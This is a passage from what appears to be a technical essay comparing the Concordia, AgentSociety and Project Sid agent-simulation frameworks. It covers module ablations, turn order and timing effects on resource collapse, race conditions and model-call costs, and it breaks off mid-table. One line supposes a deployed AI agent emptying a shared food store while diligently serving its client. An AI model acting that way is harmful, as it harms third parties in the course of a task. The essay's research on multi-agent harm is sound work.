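Altera then let 50 agents with different personalities live together for more than four hours. A language model scored each agent's likeability from its written traits and its reputation from the summaries other agents had written about it. Altera fitted a line through these pairs of scores. A slope of 1 would mean that a one-point difference in likeability corresponds to a one-point difference in reputation. Among agents assessed by at least five others, the slope was 0.373 with the social modules and 0.161 without them.

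On the fitted lines, an agent with a true score of 2 gets a reputation of about 5.1 with social modules, and one with a true score of 8 gets about 7.3. Without the modules, these reputations are 4.6 and 5.6. Agents without the modules can still tell pleasant from unpleasant neighbours, but they see most of them as nearly neutral.

The 95 per cent confidence intervals, 0.269 to 0.476 and 0.093 to 0.229, do not overlap. However, they come from 31 and 39 agents who shared a world and could gossip, so the observations are not independent. Altera's figures also show that more observers cancel out individual errors, but the group still underestimates how much its members differ. When Altera counted only agents with at least eleven observers instead of at least one, the correlation rose from 0.65 to 0.91, but the slope stayed at about 0.37.

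In the role experiment, Altera placed 30 agents with identical personalities in one village for 20 minutes and gave them a shared goal: to survive and run an efficient village. Every five to ten seconds each agent could set itself a new social goal, and GPT-4o later inferred the agent's role from five goals at a time. Agents with social awareness took on roles such as farmer, miner, guard and engineer and mostly kept to them, while agents without it chose similar roles to one another and did not stick to them. Altera ran three simulations per condition.

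This is good evidence that agents need to know what others are doing in order to divide up work, but weaker evidence that lasting professions emerge on their own. The prompt for choosing a goal listed the other agents' activities and told the agent to keep its current goal unless it had none or had already achieved it, so some of the persistence came from that instruction.

None of these experiments removed the controller. Altera's reduced baseline agent, also used in the tax experiment, kept the controller, memory and skills. The ablations are evidence that the social and action-awareness modules help, but they don't show how often the controller prevents a case like Abby's.

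### Ablations in Concordia and AgentSociety

Concordia's two main papers contain no comparable experiment. The nearest is *Validating Generative Agent-Based Models of Social Norm Enforcement* (2025), which used Concordia to test which components an agent needs to reproduce human behaviour in games about money. It compared agents with different sets of components, all running on GPT-4o. A social version had a persona and a component for reasoning about other people's minds. For a second study, the researchers added either strategic reflection or a prompt for the agent to say how it feels. These experiments test Concordia agents as models of people, so a component that doesn't help reproduce human behaviour could still matter in a population of AI systems.

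For AgentSociety, Piao and colleagues varied the messages, incomes and weather that agents faced and, in speed tests, the number of agents and processes. They did not compare agents with and without emotions or needs. The Beijing test described earlier also varied the agents' surroundings rather than their emotions or needs. These papers therefore do not show how much of an AgentSociety result comes from the needs, the emotions or the underlying model.

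### When the agent design causes the harm

In one of the smaller experiments in *Project Sid*, a chef had a limited supply of food and four hungry characters who liked him to different degrees. Over six repeats, he gave more to those he believed valued him most. In a study of food distribution, this would count as favouritism, and the characters who received less could starve. But the chef had a module for tracking how others felt about him, and Altera did not report results for a chef without it. The model alone might still have favoured friends, or it might have shared the food equally.

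A calculation with the food store shows how large such an effect could be. If the bare language model took a second portion half the time, thirty agents would take about 45 portions a round, and the store would survive. If a module that adds a need for safety raised that rate to four in five, they would take about 54, and the store would run out in the fifteenth round. The interaction would be real in both cases, but the module would have caused the collapse. A researcher can test for this by running the same agents without the module, and also by giving the original agents an unlimited store. If they take just as much when nothing is scarce, they are not responding to scarcity.

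*Sentipolis* (2026), a system whose agents carry emotions from one encounter to the next, provides evidence that emotional modules can weaken social norms. Its designers removed four mechanisms one at a time, including the link between emotion and memory and the gradual fading of emotions, and a language model rated the agents. The full system did better on continuity and believability, but it scored lower than every reduced version on empathy and on following social rules. The designers suggest that agents with emotional memories may put strong feelings above norms. That is plausible, but the empathy and rule-following scores also improved when they removed only the fading, so the link between emotion and memory may not be the whole cause.

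The effect of a module can also depend on the model. *Emergent Relational Order in LLM Agent Societies* (2026) removed modules for empathy and ethical judgement from agents running on three different models, with five random seeds per condition. Both modules contributed to social order, but their relative importance varied by model. An ablation on GPT-4o therefore cannot show what the same module does in an agent built on another model.

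The design of an agent's memory can also affect an experiment's results. *Agentic Large Language Models* includes a teaching exercise that runs one scenario twice, first with a standard memory and then with one biased towards negative events, and the bias measurably changes the agents. An agent that mostly remembers thefts has more reason to hoard than one that also remembers gifts. A simpler design leaves fewer such effects to rule out. *The Energy Society* (2026), which studies cooperation under pressure to survive, gives its agents little more than a log of actions because earlier work had found rich social behaviour with logs alone.

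Leaving out a drive can also mislead researchers. Altera lists the lack of robust innate drives, such as survival and curiosity, among Project Sid's limitations. If its agents don't fight over food, the reason may be that they don't care enough about starving, so a peaceful run is weak evidence that they are restrained.

Concordia studies are hard to compare because their agents can be built in so many ways. Five optional components allow 2⁵ = 32 different agents, before anyone changes the wording or order of the texts. If one study reports a collapse and another does not, the cause could be the components, the model, the Game Master or the scenario. Vezhnevets and colleagues recommend making as few modelling choices as possible, keeping those choices general, and varying details that should not matter. For research on harm, I would also have every study run a common reference agent, such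 as one of the ready-made sets in the newer Concordia, alongside its own design.

### Agents as people and agents as AI systems

Which modules an agent should have depends on what it represents. If Alice represents a resident of Beijing, giving her hunger assumes something about how people behave, which researchers can check against human data. If she represents a company's purchasing software, a hunger module is a mistake, because her design has to match the software the company runs.

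The wording of the prompt also matters. Concordia's standard question is what a character, such as Alice, would do next, and Project Sid's prompts begin with an instruction to suppose that the model is the person described. Both encourage the model to portray a character, whereas a deployed assistant receives a task from a user. A model that convincingly plays a greedy villager may still be a considerate assistant, or it may empty a store because it is diligently serving its client. An experiment in which models play characters cannot distinguish these possibilities.

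| | What to remove | What to add |
|---|---|---|
| Concordia | Backstory, formative memories, "what kind of person am I?" | The deployed system's instructions, memory and tools |
| AgentSociety | Hunger, tiredness, emotions, family ties | Tasks, budgets, permissions and an owner for each agent |
| Project Sid | Personality traits and human role-play | The deployed agent's own control loop and tools |

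Of the three, Concordia needs the least rebuilding to test AI systems rather than simulated people. Vezhnevets and colleagues suggested in 2023 that its agents could work as assistants, such as a digital secretary that manages someone's social calendar. The Evaluationist use in the 2025 redesign also tests AI systems. A researcher could put a complete commercial agent behind the acting component, as long as no other component gives it a human personality.

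AgentSociety needs a different source of motivation, because its agents act to satisfy human needs. Piao and colleagues say that the simulator currently focuses on human individuals, and they mention AI legislators only as future work. Project Sid has fewer human drives to remove, but researchers would first have to rebuild the system. Its agent architecture, PIANO, is also a poor match for a deployed agent that works through one task at a time, because PIANO's parallel modules can clash in ways that such an agent's could not.

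### Are better agents enough?

Even a perfectly designed Alice would not determine what happens to the store. Li and Tao (2026), in *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation*, argue that researchers too often assume that putting believable characters in a network will produce a realistic society. One of their two main objections is that a believable character may reach its decisions in the wrong way, because many different decision rules produce equally plausible text. The other is that much of what happens in a society depends on rules, incentives and access to information, which conversation between agents does not supply.

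Both objections apply to the food store. Alice may take a single portion because she understands the risk, or because it never occurred to her to take two. The two cases look the same until a neighbour suggests hoarding. The same thirty agents may also behave differently if they can see the stock, or if somebody punishes those who take too much.

Li and Tao define a simulation by its agents, its starting conditions, who sees what, who may act when, and how actions change the world. They want researchers to vary these parts one at a time and to report the spread of results across repeated runs, instead of a few convincing transcripts.

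Li and Tao also argue that giving an agent a better mind does not determine what information it receives or which rules are enforced. They are responding to a view they attribute to Anthis and colleagues (2025), that the main bottleneck is how faithfully each agent reproduces a human being and that realistic collective behaviour will follow once that is solved. They answer a second objection, that explicit rules bring back the rigidity of older models and reduce the language model to a narrator, by arguing that leaving rules out of the code only moves the assumptions into prompts and schedules, where they are harder to inspect.

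The first reply seems right, and the Beijing test supports it, since much of the realism in people's movements came from the map. The worry about rigidity is more serious for research on harm, because a fully coded world can exclude the action that would have caused the damage. But Li and Tao ask only that the important rules be explicit. None of the three frameworks relies on agents alone, although a Concordia simulation without grounded variables comes close.

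Li and Tao limit their argument to agents that stand for people. If an experiment studies AI systems and uses the same model and harness as the deployed product, the objection about believable characters largely disappears, because the agent is no longer an imitation, but the objection about the environment remains. Researchers can also compare such simulations with real populations of AI agents. Li and Tao mention Moltbook, a social network for agents only, where tens of thousands of them reportedly developed token economies, forms of government and a religion. This is weak evidence about human society, but a simulation of interacting AI agents should be able to reproduce some of these developments.

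## When agents act, and in what order

If Alice sees Bob take a second portion before her own turn comes, she may copy him. If they choose at the same moment, she can't. Timing can therefore change what a population does even when the agents and the world's rules stay the same. Descriptions of frameworks often blur this, because developers call a simulation "asynchronous" when it has any of three separate features:

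- Parallel computation: the software sends many agents' model calls at the same time. If each call takes five seconds, thirty agents need 150 seconds one after another but only about five in parallel.
- Free order: agents act without waiting for a turn, so an agent that finishes thinking sooner also acts sooner.
- Real time: the world keeps moving while agents think. An agent that thinks for five seconds acts in a world that is five seconds older.

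A program can pause the simulated world, compute thirty agents' decisions in parallel, and then carry them out in a fixed order. This saves the researcher time, but agents who decide from the same snapshot can't react to each other until the next round.

| | Parallel computation | Free order | World moves while agents think |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concordia, 2023 | Optional for agents | No, unless turns run concurrently | No |
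| Concordia, current | Depends on the engine | With the asynchronous engine | No, time advances by steps |
| AgentSociety (1.x) | Yes | Within a round | Fixed at 300 seconds per round |
| AgentSociety 2 | Yes | Within a step | No |
| Project Sid | Yes | Yes | Yes |

### Concordia's turns and engines

In the 2023 version of Concordia, every agent gets one turn per step, normally in random order. Vezhnevets and colleagues compare this to initiative in Dungeons & Dragons. A setting determines whether the clock advances after each turn or only after every agent has acted. In the second case, the agents act "quasi-simultaneously". Their turns share the same clock time, but the Game Master still handles them one by one, so an agent late in the order may already know what earlier agents did.

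The timing of the clock is easy to overlook, but it can determine whether agents deplete a shared resource. Suppose the clock moves in one-hour steps and a food store regrows by a fifth every hour. If the clock advances once everybody has acted, the store regrows once per round, and thirty hoarders will deplete it. If the clock advances after every turn, the store regrows thirty times per round, and the same hoarders will have little effect on it.

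Concordia has an optional flag that runs the agents' turns concurrently. Vezhnevets and colleagues say that this makes the simulation much faster but often leads to inconsistencies, and that users should try it at their own risk. The inconsistencies probably arise because the Game Master decides the outcome of one agent's action from a description of the world that does not yet include the others' actions.

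Concordia also updates the components within a single agent concurrently, in no guaranteed order, because it spends most of its time waiting for model calls. If one component summarises what Alice has seen and another uses that summary to rate her worry, the rating may rest on an outdated summary. Concordia includes a wrapper that forces chosen components to update in sequence, and an experiment on panic should probably use it.

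The 2025 redesign turned these options into separate engines. Vezhnevets and colleagues write that the sequential engine suits dialogue, the simultaneous engine suits markets where all traders submit orders at once, and fully asynchronous operation suits social media, where users post whenever they like. An agent takes at most one action per step, but a step can represent any length of time.

The United Nations University (UNU) has a form-based tool for Concordia 2.4.0 that runs a peace negotiation sequentially, a sealed-bid auction simultaneously and a social media debate asynchronously. Users can choose a fixed turn order, a random one or one that the Game Master decides. If the Game Master decides, its language model might keep calling on the most talkative agents, which would give them more chances to take food as well as to speak.

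Users set the clock separately from the engine. The clock can advance by a fixed amount, from one minute to a day, or by different amounts at different hours. A language model can also determine how much time has passed. This may suit an open-ended story, but in the food store the model would also determine how often the food regrows.

The asynchronous game master for social media assigns each agent an activity rate. Rates up to 1 work as probabilities, so an agent with a rate of 0.2 is active about a fifth of the time. A seed makes the random draws repeatable. These draws largely determine which agents post, and a slow model does not automatically stop an agent from posting.

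### Is the Game Master a bottleneck?

Zhang and colleagues criticise Concordia because its Game Master runs on a language model, which they say creates a bottleneck that severely limits large simulations. They cite the 2023 version and did not time it themselves, but a rough calculation illustrates their point.

If each agent's decision takes one five-second model call and the Game Master's ruling on it takes another, a round with N agents takes 10N seconds when all the calls run in sequence. If the agents decide in parallel but the Game Master still rules on their actions one at a time, the round takes 5 + 5N seconds. A round with thirty agents then takes 155 seconds instead of 300, and one with a thousand agents takes 83 minutes instead of 167. Parallel decisions can never make a round more than twice as fast, however many agents there are.

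The newer engines don't remove this limit by themselves. Google DeepMind describes the engine as a loop that collects agents' actions and passes them to the Game Master to resolve, so the Game Master remains part of every step. A designer can speed up the Game Master in three ways. It can rule on all the actions in one call, which works for thirty agents, but with a thousand agents the model would have to settle a thousand claims in a single answer. It can make many rulings in parallel, but then each ruling is made without taking the others into account. Or it can leave the rulings to code, which takes almost no time.

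*A Simulation System Towards Solving Societal-Scale Manipulation* (2024) describes a social media simulation built on Concordia, and calls the Game Master a "centralized controller". To make the simulation larger, its developers dropped the physical world, replaced the parts of Concordia that coordinated it with ones made for online activity, and ran several steps of the agents' processing in parallel. They also removed components that the agents didn't need, such as those for bodily states. The paper supports both sides of the dispute, because the standard design was too slow for the developers' purpose, but they could fix it while still using Concordia.

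Simulating social media probably helped them, because two people can post at the same moment without interfering with each other. If two people grab the same loaf, the simulation has to decide who gets it. The criticism by Zhang and colleagues is therefore right about a Game Master whose model must judge conflicting actions one at a time, but too broad if applied to Concordia as a whole. Still, the largest of UNU's 38 ready-made scenarios has seven agents, and running a thousand would take some engineering.

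### AgentSociety's groups and clock

Zhang and colleagues first tried to run each agent in AgentSociety's city as its own process, using Ray, which spreads Python programs across processors and machines. Each process opened its own network connections, and with tens of thousands of agents the computers ran out of memory and network ports.

AgentSociety divides the agents evenly into groups and runs each group in one process. With 30,000 agents in eight groups, for example, each process handles 3,750 agents, which share its connections. While one agent waits for its language model to respond, the process moves on to the next. This works well because agents spend most of their time waiting.

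Messages pass through Redis, a database that can also forward messages as they arrive. Each agent subscribes to its own channel, and outside programs can use the same channels, for instance to interview an agent during a run. The version that Piao and colleagues described in February 2025 used MQTT, another messaging system, instead.

The early version also had trouble with timing, because a language model's response time varies with the load on its server and the city's simulator also runs at varying speed. Suppose the city advances one minute for every real second. An agent whose model answers in five seconds can reconsider its plans every five simulated minutes. If the answer takes fifteen seconds, the agent falls fifteen simulated minutes behind and misses a bus it might have caught had the server been less busy.

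Such delays would also distort comparisons between small and large populations. In the speed test by Zhang and colleagues, the average model call took about 5 seconds with 1,000 agents and more than two minutes with 30,000. Without a common clock, agents in the larger city would have reacted far more slowly in simulated time, and a researcher might have mistaken this computing delay for an effect of population size on behavior.

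Zhang and colleagues adopted a clock manager from Mirage, an earlier city simulator. By default, one round of agent decisions corresponds to 300 one-second steps in the city, however long the model calls take. A busy server now makes the experiment take longer but doesn't change the simulated time between decisions.

The fixed step has its own drawback, because agents normally make new decisions only every five minutes, while the traffic simulator moves them every second. In that time, a pedestrian covers about 400 metres, and someone fleeing a fire may reach a blocked exit and be unable to reconsider until the next round.

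The length of a time step also affects how fast rumours spread. Suppose agents deal with their messages once per round, and everyone who has heard that the store is running out tells one new person each time. The number of people who know doubles every round, so the rumour reaches a thousand agents after ten rounds. That takes 50 simulated minutes with a five-minute step, but only five minutes with a 30-second step. The speed of the panic would then depend on the clock setting, so a researcher should not report it as a finding about the agents. The shorter step also requires ten times as many rounds, and roughly ten times as many model calls, for each simulated hour.

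The clock also doesn't determine the order in which agents act within a round. Agents in a group send their requests concurrently, and Zhang and colleagues describe no rule that holds messages back until the round ends. A fast agent's message may therefore reach a slower agent before the slower one has decided what to do, even though both act at the same simulated time.

### How AgentSociety 2 schedules a step

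AgentSociety 2's *Architecture and Scalability* describes a similar scheme. The software splits the agents into batches of 256 by default and sends the batches to different processors. Once all of them have finished, it updates the environment and then advances the clock. The researcher sets the length of each step in seconds; the example in the code uses an hour.

Agents reach the environment through one shared router, so they all see the same state, including changes that faster agents have just made. But the environment's clock does not advance while they act. AgentSociety 2 notes that some modules use this clock to date social media posts, so all posts from one step have the same timestamp. If a false rumour and its correction appear in the same step, their timestamps will not show which came first.

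An agent's position in the researcher's list can also affect when it acts. With 10,000 agents there are 40 batches, and a computer with 16 processor cores runs at most 16 at a time by default. The first 4,096 agents can start immediately, while the rest wait for a free core. If a store has less stock than the agents want in total, those near the end of the list are more likely to find it sold out.

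How agents run within a batch is less clear. *Architecture and Scalability* says they run concurrently, but according to a comment in AgentSociety 2's *Source code for agentsociety2.society.society*, they run one after another. The difference usually affects only speed. But an experiment with thirty agents fits into a single batch, and if they run in sequence, agent 1 reaches the store before agent 30 in every step of every run. A researcher should check the logs to see which description is correct, or shuffle the list of agents between runs.

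### Project Sid in real time

In *Project Sid*, the Minecraft server keeps running while the agents' models generate responses. Altera chose this design because it saw turns as one of the constraints that kept earlier agents from being fully autonomous, and because it wanted its agents to interact with human players, who won't wait for a model to finish.

An agent in such a world needs to react quickly when something attacks it, so PIANO's modules run at different speeds. Reflexes use small neural networks instead of a language model, and they don't have to wait for the slower module that sets goals. However, a plan can be out of date by the time it is ready. If Alice's goal module takes eight seconds to produce a plan to save food for her neighbours, Bob may have already emptied the chest.

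Altera's tax experiment shows how real time can affect a measurement. Every two minutes, agents received a signal and then had 20 seconds to pay into a community chest. An agent that takes eight seconds to respond has twelve left to reach the chest and make its deposit. In the data, an agent that arrives too late looks the same as one that evades the tax. Altera's agents paid about the required fifth on average, so most evidently managed in time, but a slower model might seem less law-abiding because its agents miss the deadline.

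Real time also explains why unresponsive agents were a serious problem in Altera's runs with more than 1,000 agents, and why Altera based its large-scale results on runs with 500. In AgentSociety, an overloaded model server mostly makes the researcher wait. In Project Sid, the world keeps running while the affected agents can't gather food, answer a neighbour or pass on a rumour until they recover. If many agents are affected, the population might seem calm only because they aren't responding.

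Altera used a single run, lasting 9,000 seconds (two and a half hours), for its results on memes and religion. Events would have happened in a different order in a second run, and since the whole population counts as one observation, nobody can tell how much the outcome would have varied. Repetition is also slow because the simulation runs in real time, so each run of this length takes another two and a half hours.

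### Two agents and the last ten units

Suppose a store holds 10 units, and Alice and Bob each try to take all of them at the same moment.

When two agents try to take the same food under Concordia's sequential engine, the one with the earlier turn gets it, provided the stock is tracked in code. A fixed order favours the same agent every time, while a random order gives each an even chance. The Game Master waits for both agents, so running on a slower model doesn't put an agent at a disadvantage.

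The simultaneous engine collects both actions before the Game Master rules on them. If a language model makes the ruling, it might split the food, let Alice push Bob aside or have the sack tear open, and the outcome might change in a rerun. The ruling may also favour the agent named first in the prompt. A coded rule, such as an equal split or a draw with a recorded seed, avoids both problems. With the asynchronous engine, the first action to arrive will probably win unless the designer adds such a rule.

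In AgentSociety's original city, the equivalent would be Alice and Bob both trying to withdraw the last 10 coins in the same round from a shared account that the researcher had added. If the account code rejects overdrafts, the coins go to whoever's request arrives first. The requests are simultaneous in simulated time, but their order of arrival depends on how quickly the language model answers each agent, so the winner may change in a rerun.

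In AgentSociety 2, both requests go to the shared router, which runs as a Ray actor, a long-lived process that receives calls from other programs. Ray's *Pattern* explains that such an actor normally finishes one call before it starts the next, but can switch between calls if its methods are written to pause while they wait. The method through which agents address the router is of this kind. The following could therefore happen:

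1. The program written for Alice reads the stock and finds 10 units.
2. It pauses, and the program written for Bob also finds 10.
3. Alice's program takes 10 units, leaving none.
4. Bob's program takes another 10, leaving minus 10.

Programmers call this a race condition. To prevent it, the tool that hands out food must check the stock and reduce it in one uninterrupted operation. Then the earlier request gets everything and the later one fails.

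In Project Sid, the Minecraft server lets only one agent take each item. When several agents want the food in a chest, the first to reach it and empty it gets the food. Which agent that is depends partly on distance, model speed and network conditions, so a rerun could easily have a different result.

| | Who gets the 10 units | Same winner in a rerun? | Does a slow model lose? |
|---|---|---|---|
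| Concordia, sequential | Agent with the earlier turn | If the order is fixed or seeded | No |
| Concordia, simultaneous | Game Master or coded rule decides | With a fixed or seeded rule | No |
| Concordia, asynchronous | Probably the first to act | Not reliably | Possibly |
| AgentSociety city | First request to arrive | Not reliably | Usually |
| AgentSociety 2 | First request, or both without a proper check | Not reliably | Usually, if agents run concurrently |
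| Project Sid | First agent to empty the chest | Not reliably | Usually |

Even the "if" and "with" entries assume that Alice and Bob both reach for the food again. A fixed order makes the procedure repeatable, but the result may still differ because language models can give different answers to the same prompt. AgentSociety 2 can replay a finished run, but only as a record for later analysis. A researcher still has to repeat the whole simulation many times to find out what usually happens.

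How much does speed matter? If response times vary randomly and follow an exponential distribution, the chance that Alice answers before Bob is

P(Alice first) = b / (a + b)

where a and b are their average response times. If Alice's model takes 4 seconds on average and Bob's takes 6, she wins 60 per cent of the time. In an experiment that mixes two models, the slower one would end up with less food, and a researcher might praise its restraint.

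In AgentSociety 2, a researcher can keep response speed from affecting who gets food. The tool that agents call can record their claims without handing anything out. The environment updates only after every agent has acted, so its code can then distribute the food by a seeded draw. The same claims always lead to the same distribution. Concordia's simultaneous engine can do the same, but in Project Sid a researcher would have to close the chest for a while, giving up some of the real-time interaction that Altera wanted.

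### Which harms depend on timing

The gradual ruin of the food store hardly depends on timing. If all thirty agents hoard, they take the same total regardless of who goes first. Order begins to matter only in the tenth round, when the collapse is already unavoidable and the remaining 50 or so portions are too few for everyone to take two. The first 25 agents get two each and the last five get nothing.

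This changes if agents react to what they see. Suppose the first agent hoards from the start, the second hoards once it has seen one hoarder, the third once it has seen two, and so on up to the thirtieth, which needs to see 29. Once an agent starts hoarding, it continues. This is a simple threshold model of panic, and the order of turns has a huge effect on it:

| Order of turns | Rounds until all thirty hoard |
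|---|---|
| Most easily alarmed first | 1 |
| New random order each round | About 18 |
| Everyone at once | 30 |
| Most easily alarmed last | 30 |

When the most easily alarmed agents go first, each sees enough hoarding to join in immediately, and the store runs out in the tenth round. When all the agents act at once, only one new agent joins per round. The store stays full for the first 20 rounds, starts to shrink once there are 21 hoarders, and runs out in the 34th round. A researcher who stopped the simultaneous version after 20 rounds would report a stable population, although identical agents acting in sequence emptied the store in ten.

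In bank runs, stampedes and market crashes, each person's reason to act depends on how many others have already acted. Races for a limited resource depend on timing even more directly. Experiments on these harms have to report the order of turns, the length of a step and what agents could see before they acted. Five-minute rounds are too long for a crash that unfolds in seconds, though they may be short enough for a shortage that builds up over several days.

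Timing matters less for favouritism, tax evasion, private lies and steady overuse, as long as every agent has enough time to act. Researchers can study these harms with simple turns, which are easier to repeat and audit. They can check whether timing matters by running the same agents in a fixed order, in the reverse order and all at once. If a collapse occurs under only one of these schedules, timing is part of the cause.

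Some effects of speed are realistic, however. When companies deploy AI agents to trade or to book scarce appointments, slow agents lose to faster ones. But an agent's delay in a simulation depends on the researcher's servers and how many other agents are using them, so it may bear little relation to the delay in the deployed product. For a study of races, it is better to assign each agent a delay in simulated time, based on measurements of the real system, and to vary it deliberately. The researcher can then tell whether faster agents make a run on the store more likely or only do better than slower ones when a run happens.

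## What each additional agent costs in model calls

The three frameworks differ greatly in how fast the number of model calls grows as a researcher adds agents. Providers usually charge by the token, a piece of text that averages about three quarters of an English word. They charge separately for the tokens a model reads (input) and those it writes (output). One formula covers all three frameworks:

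total tokens = T × (N × c × ℓ + W × m)

Here T is the number of rounds, N the number of agents, c the number of calls each agent makes per round, and ℓ the average number of tokens per agent call. The world, such as a Game Master, makes W calls per round with m tokens each.

Suppose thirty agents live off the food store for ten rounds, each agent makes one 410-token call per round, and Python code tracks the stock. Then W is zero and the run uses 30 × 10 × 410 = 123,000 tokens. Each additional agent adds 4,100 tokens, whether it is the 31st or the 30,000th. If W grows faster than N, each new agent adds more tokens than the one before.

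The formula leaves out calls before the first round, such as those that write an agent's backstory, and calls that analyse the results afterwards.

### AgentSociety's speed test

Zhang and colleagues ran 1,000 to 30,000 agents on Qwen2.5-7B, using 24 Nvidia A800 data-centre GPUs that each ran their own copy of the model. Each agent made about one call per round. A call averaged 348 input tokens (roughly 260 words) and 62 output tokens (fewer than 50 words).

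The city simulator makes no model calls, so W is zero, and its ordinary computing time grows much more slowly than the population. When Piao and colleagues tested the simulator separately, a step took 8.6 milliseconds with 1,000 people and 168 milliseconds with a million, about twenty times as long.

A simulated day has 288 rounds, each covering 300 simulated seconds. For each population, the table shows the shortest round time that Zhang and colleagues measured, multiplied by 288.

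| Agents | Fastest round | Time for a simulated day | GPU-seconds per agent per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 13 seconds | 1.1 hours | 91 |
| 3,000 | 29 seconds | 2.3 hours | 67 |
| 10,000 | 81 seconds | 6.5 hours | 56 |
| 30,000 | 252 seconds | 20.1 hours | 58 |

With 30,000 agents, each one uses about 100,000 input tokens, 18,000 output tokens and 58 seconds of one GPU's time per simulated day, or 484 GPU-hours for the whole population. GPU time per agent falls at first as the population grows, probably because a small population doesn't keep 24 GPUs busy, and is roughly constant from 10,000 agents upwards.

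The simulation ran only slightly faster than real time, taking 252 seconds per round with eight agent groups. With four groups, a round took 327 seconds, longer than the 300 seconds it represents, and with sixteen, so many requests failed that there was no result. Counting only usable answers also understates the number of calls. In a run with 3,000 agents in sixteen groups, only 85 per cent of requests succeeded, so the software sent about 3,500 requests per round to get 2,976 usable answers.

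Adding GPUs shortens the wait but leaves the GPU time per agent about the same. Zhang and colleagues found that speed rose in proportion to the number of GPUs as long as all calls succeeded. With 3,000 agents, the test failed on eight GPUs or fewer.

The figures for a full day assume that all 288 rounds resemble the ten that Zhang and colleagues measured. Sleeping agents might need fewer calls. Agents that remember more would need longer prompts, and this can matter more than the number of calls. If an agent reread a complete log each round, and the log grew by 50 tokens per round, it would read about 2 million tokens of log by midnight, twenty times the input in the estimate above. Retrieving only the relevant memories avoids most of this reading, but the agent can then overlook something important.

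### Thirty thousand agents and 71 messages

In the fastest run with 30,000 agents, the messaging system carried about 71 messages per round, or one for every 424 agents. At that rate, each agent sends less than one message a day on average. The run shows that the software can handle 30,000 agents side by side, but it barely tested the interaction between agents that collective harm depends on.

In the main AgentSociety paper, Piao and colleagues report about 500 interactions per agent per day, a figure that includes every exchange with the environment. Of the 492 in their breakdown of a typical day, 466 are requests for information from the urban space, and only 9 are messages to other agents. At this rate, the 5 million interactions they report for 10,000 agents would include about 91,000 messages. Ordinary code handles the information requests, so 500 interactions do not require 500 model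 calls.

Messages add model calls because an agent usually needs the model to understand and answer them. Suppose each message leads to one extra call. At nine messages a day, 30,000 agents would send about 946 per round, adding only 3 per cent to the calls. But if a rumour about the food store made every agent write to five friends in the same round, there would be 150,000 extra calls. The total would be six times as high, and a round would take about 25 minutes instead of four.

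The expensive part is deciding what to reply, and delivering the messages would not be a problem. In a separate test with 100,000 senders and no language model, Piao and colleagues measured 44,700 messages per second. A researcher should budget for the replies agents will write during the panic rather than on a quiet day, because limiting messages to save money could stop the panic.

### The same bill, a twelvefold wait

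Piao and colleagues also tested the whole simulator with DeepSeek-V3, a much larger model called over the internet. They ran 1,000 and 10,000 agents for five rounds during the provider's off-peak hours. With 10,000 agents, a call averaged about 430 input and 76 output tokens.

The paper lists about 54,000 calls for 10,000 agents but doesn't specify whether these cover one round or all five. If they cover all five, each agent made 1.08 calls per round, which fits the later test by Zhang and colleagues. A simulated day would then take about 134,000 input tokens per agent, or five times as many if the calls cover only one round. The lower figure seems more likely, but anyone planning a large run should first count the calls in a short trial.

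A round with 10,000 agents took 5,681 seconds with eight agent groups, 1,422 with sixteen and 459 with thirty-two. The number of tokens was almost identical, so a provider that charges by the token would have charged about the same each time.

Piao and colleagues attribute the shorter rounds to running more processes in parallel. That probably helped, but the average model call also took 53 seconds in the run with eight groups and less than 4 seconds in the run with sixteen. Part of the difference may have come from the load on the provider's servers, which the researchers could not control.

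### Concordia's observations grow with the square of the population

In Concordia the world can make most of the calls. The number follows from the equations that Vezhnevets and colleagues published in 2023. Suppose each agent has k components and the Game Master has g, and each component needs one model call to update. In a round in which all N agents act once:

1. Each agent updates its components and chooses an action, which takes N(k + 1) calls.
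2. For each action, the Game Master updates its own components and writes an event statement, which takes N(g + 1) calls.
3. For each event, the Game Master writes an observation for every agent, including the one that acted, which takes N² calls.

Together this gives

calls per round = N(k + 1) + N(g + 1) + N²

Ten agents with three components each need 40 + 40 + 100 = 180 calls per round. Thirty such agents need 1,140, and a thousand need 1,008,000. The eleventh agent adds 29 calls to each round, while the 1,001st adds 2,009, because every existing agent has to be told about the new agent's actions and the new agent about theirs.

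The formula is an estimate, and the actual number of calls can be higher. In the 2023 code, each of the Game Master's components can update three times during an agent's turn. If every update needed a model call, ten agents would need 240 calls instead of 180. The Game Master may also reason in several steps before it determines an event.

In the 2025 redesign by Vezhnevets and colleagues, an agent with one acting component and three context components that each call the model once still needs about four calls per action. The Game Master can need more calls than the formula gives. In UNU's tool, for example, the model chooses who acts next and whether to end the simulation early, which could add up to 20 calls per round for ten agents.

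The N² term is the one to remove. Leaving out agents who did not notice an event saves few calls if the Game Master needs a separate call to judge whether each agent noticed. A designer can instead use one call to list the witnesses and send them all the same sentence, or let code pick the agents in the same place. The table shows how this changes the number of calls per round, again with three components per agent.

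| How the world works | 10 agents | 30 agents | 1,000 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate observation of every event for every agent | 180 | 1,140 | 1,008,000 |
| One call lists the witnesses, who get the same text | 90 | 270 | 9,000 |
| Game Master rules on all actions at once, then writes one observation per agent | 54 | 154 | 5,004 |
| World entirely in code | 40 | 120 | 4,000 |
| World and agents' components in code | 10 | 30 | 1,000 |

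The last row matches AgentSociety's one call per agent per round. Most of the difference in model calls between the two frameworks therefore comes from how much work the designer gives to the language model, which a Concordia user can change.

The number of calls can understate the computation required, because calls can also get longer as agents are added. If the Game Master rules on a thousand actions at once and each takes 20 tokens to describe, the list alone has 20,000 tokens. If it then rereads the list for each of the thousand observations, it reads 20 million tokens per round. Total tokens therefore still grow with the square of the population, even though the number of calls grows only in proportion to it. A million separate calls of 410 tokens each would use far more, 410 million tokens.

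Some of these ways of reducing model calls also change the experiment. When all witnesses get the same sentence, Bob cannot see a theft where Carla sees a purchase, so a panic can't start from that misunderstanding. This hardly matters in a study of overuse, where the agents mainly need to know how much food is left, but differences between witnesses' accounts may be the main subject of a study of rumours.

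Small Concordia simulations are practical even with the full formula. UNU's ready-made fishery scenario, in which a community must keep a resource from collapsing, has four agents and 20 steps. If each agent has three components, a round takes 48 calls. If each step is a full round, the run takes 960 calls, or 80 minutes at five seconds per call with no parallel computation. By default, the tool's web page stops waiting for a simulation after three hours. At the same speed, 30 agents would not finish their second round in that time.

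### A lower bound for Project Sid

Project Sid has no rounds, so the number of model calls each agent makes depends on how long it runs. In the role experiment described in *Project Sid*, each agent set itself a new social goal every five to ten seconds. If each goal takes one model call, an agent makes 360 to 720 calls per hour to set social goals.

| Experiment | Agents | Length | Calls for goals alone |
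|---|---|---|---|
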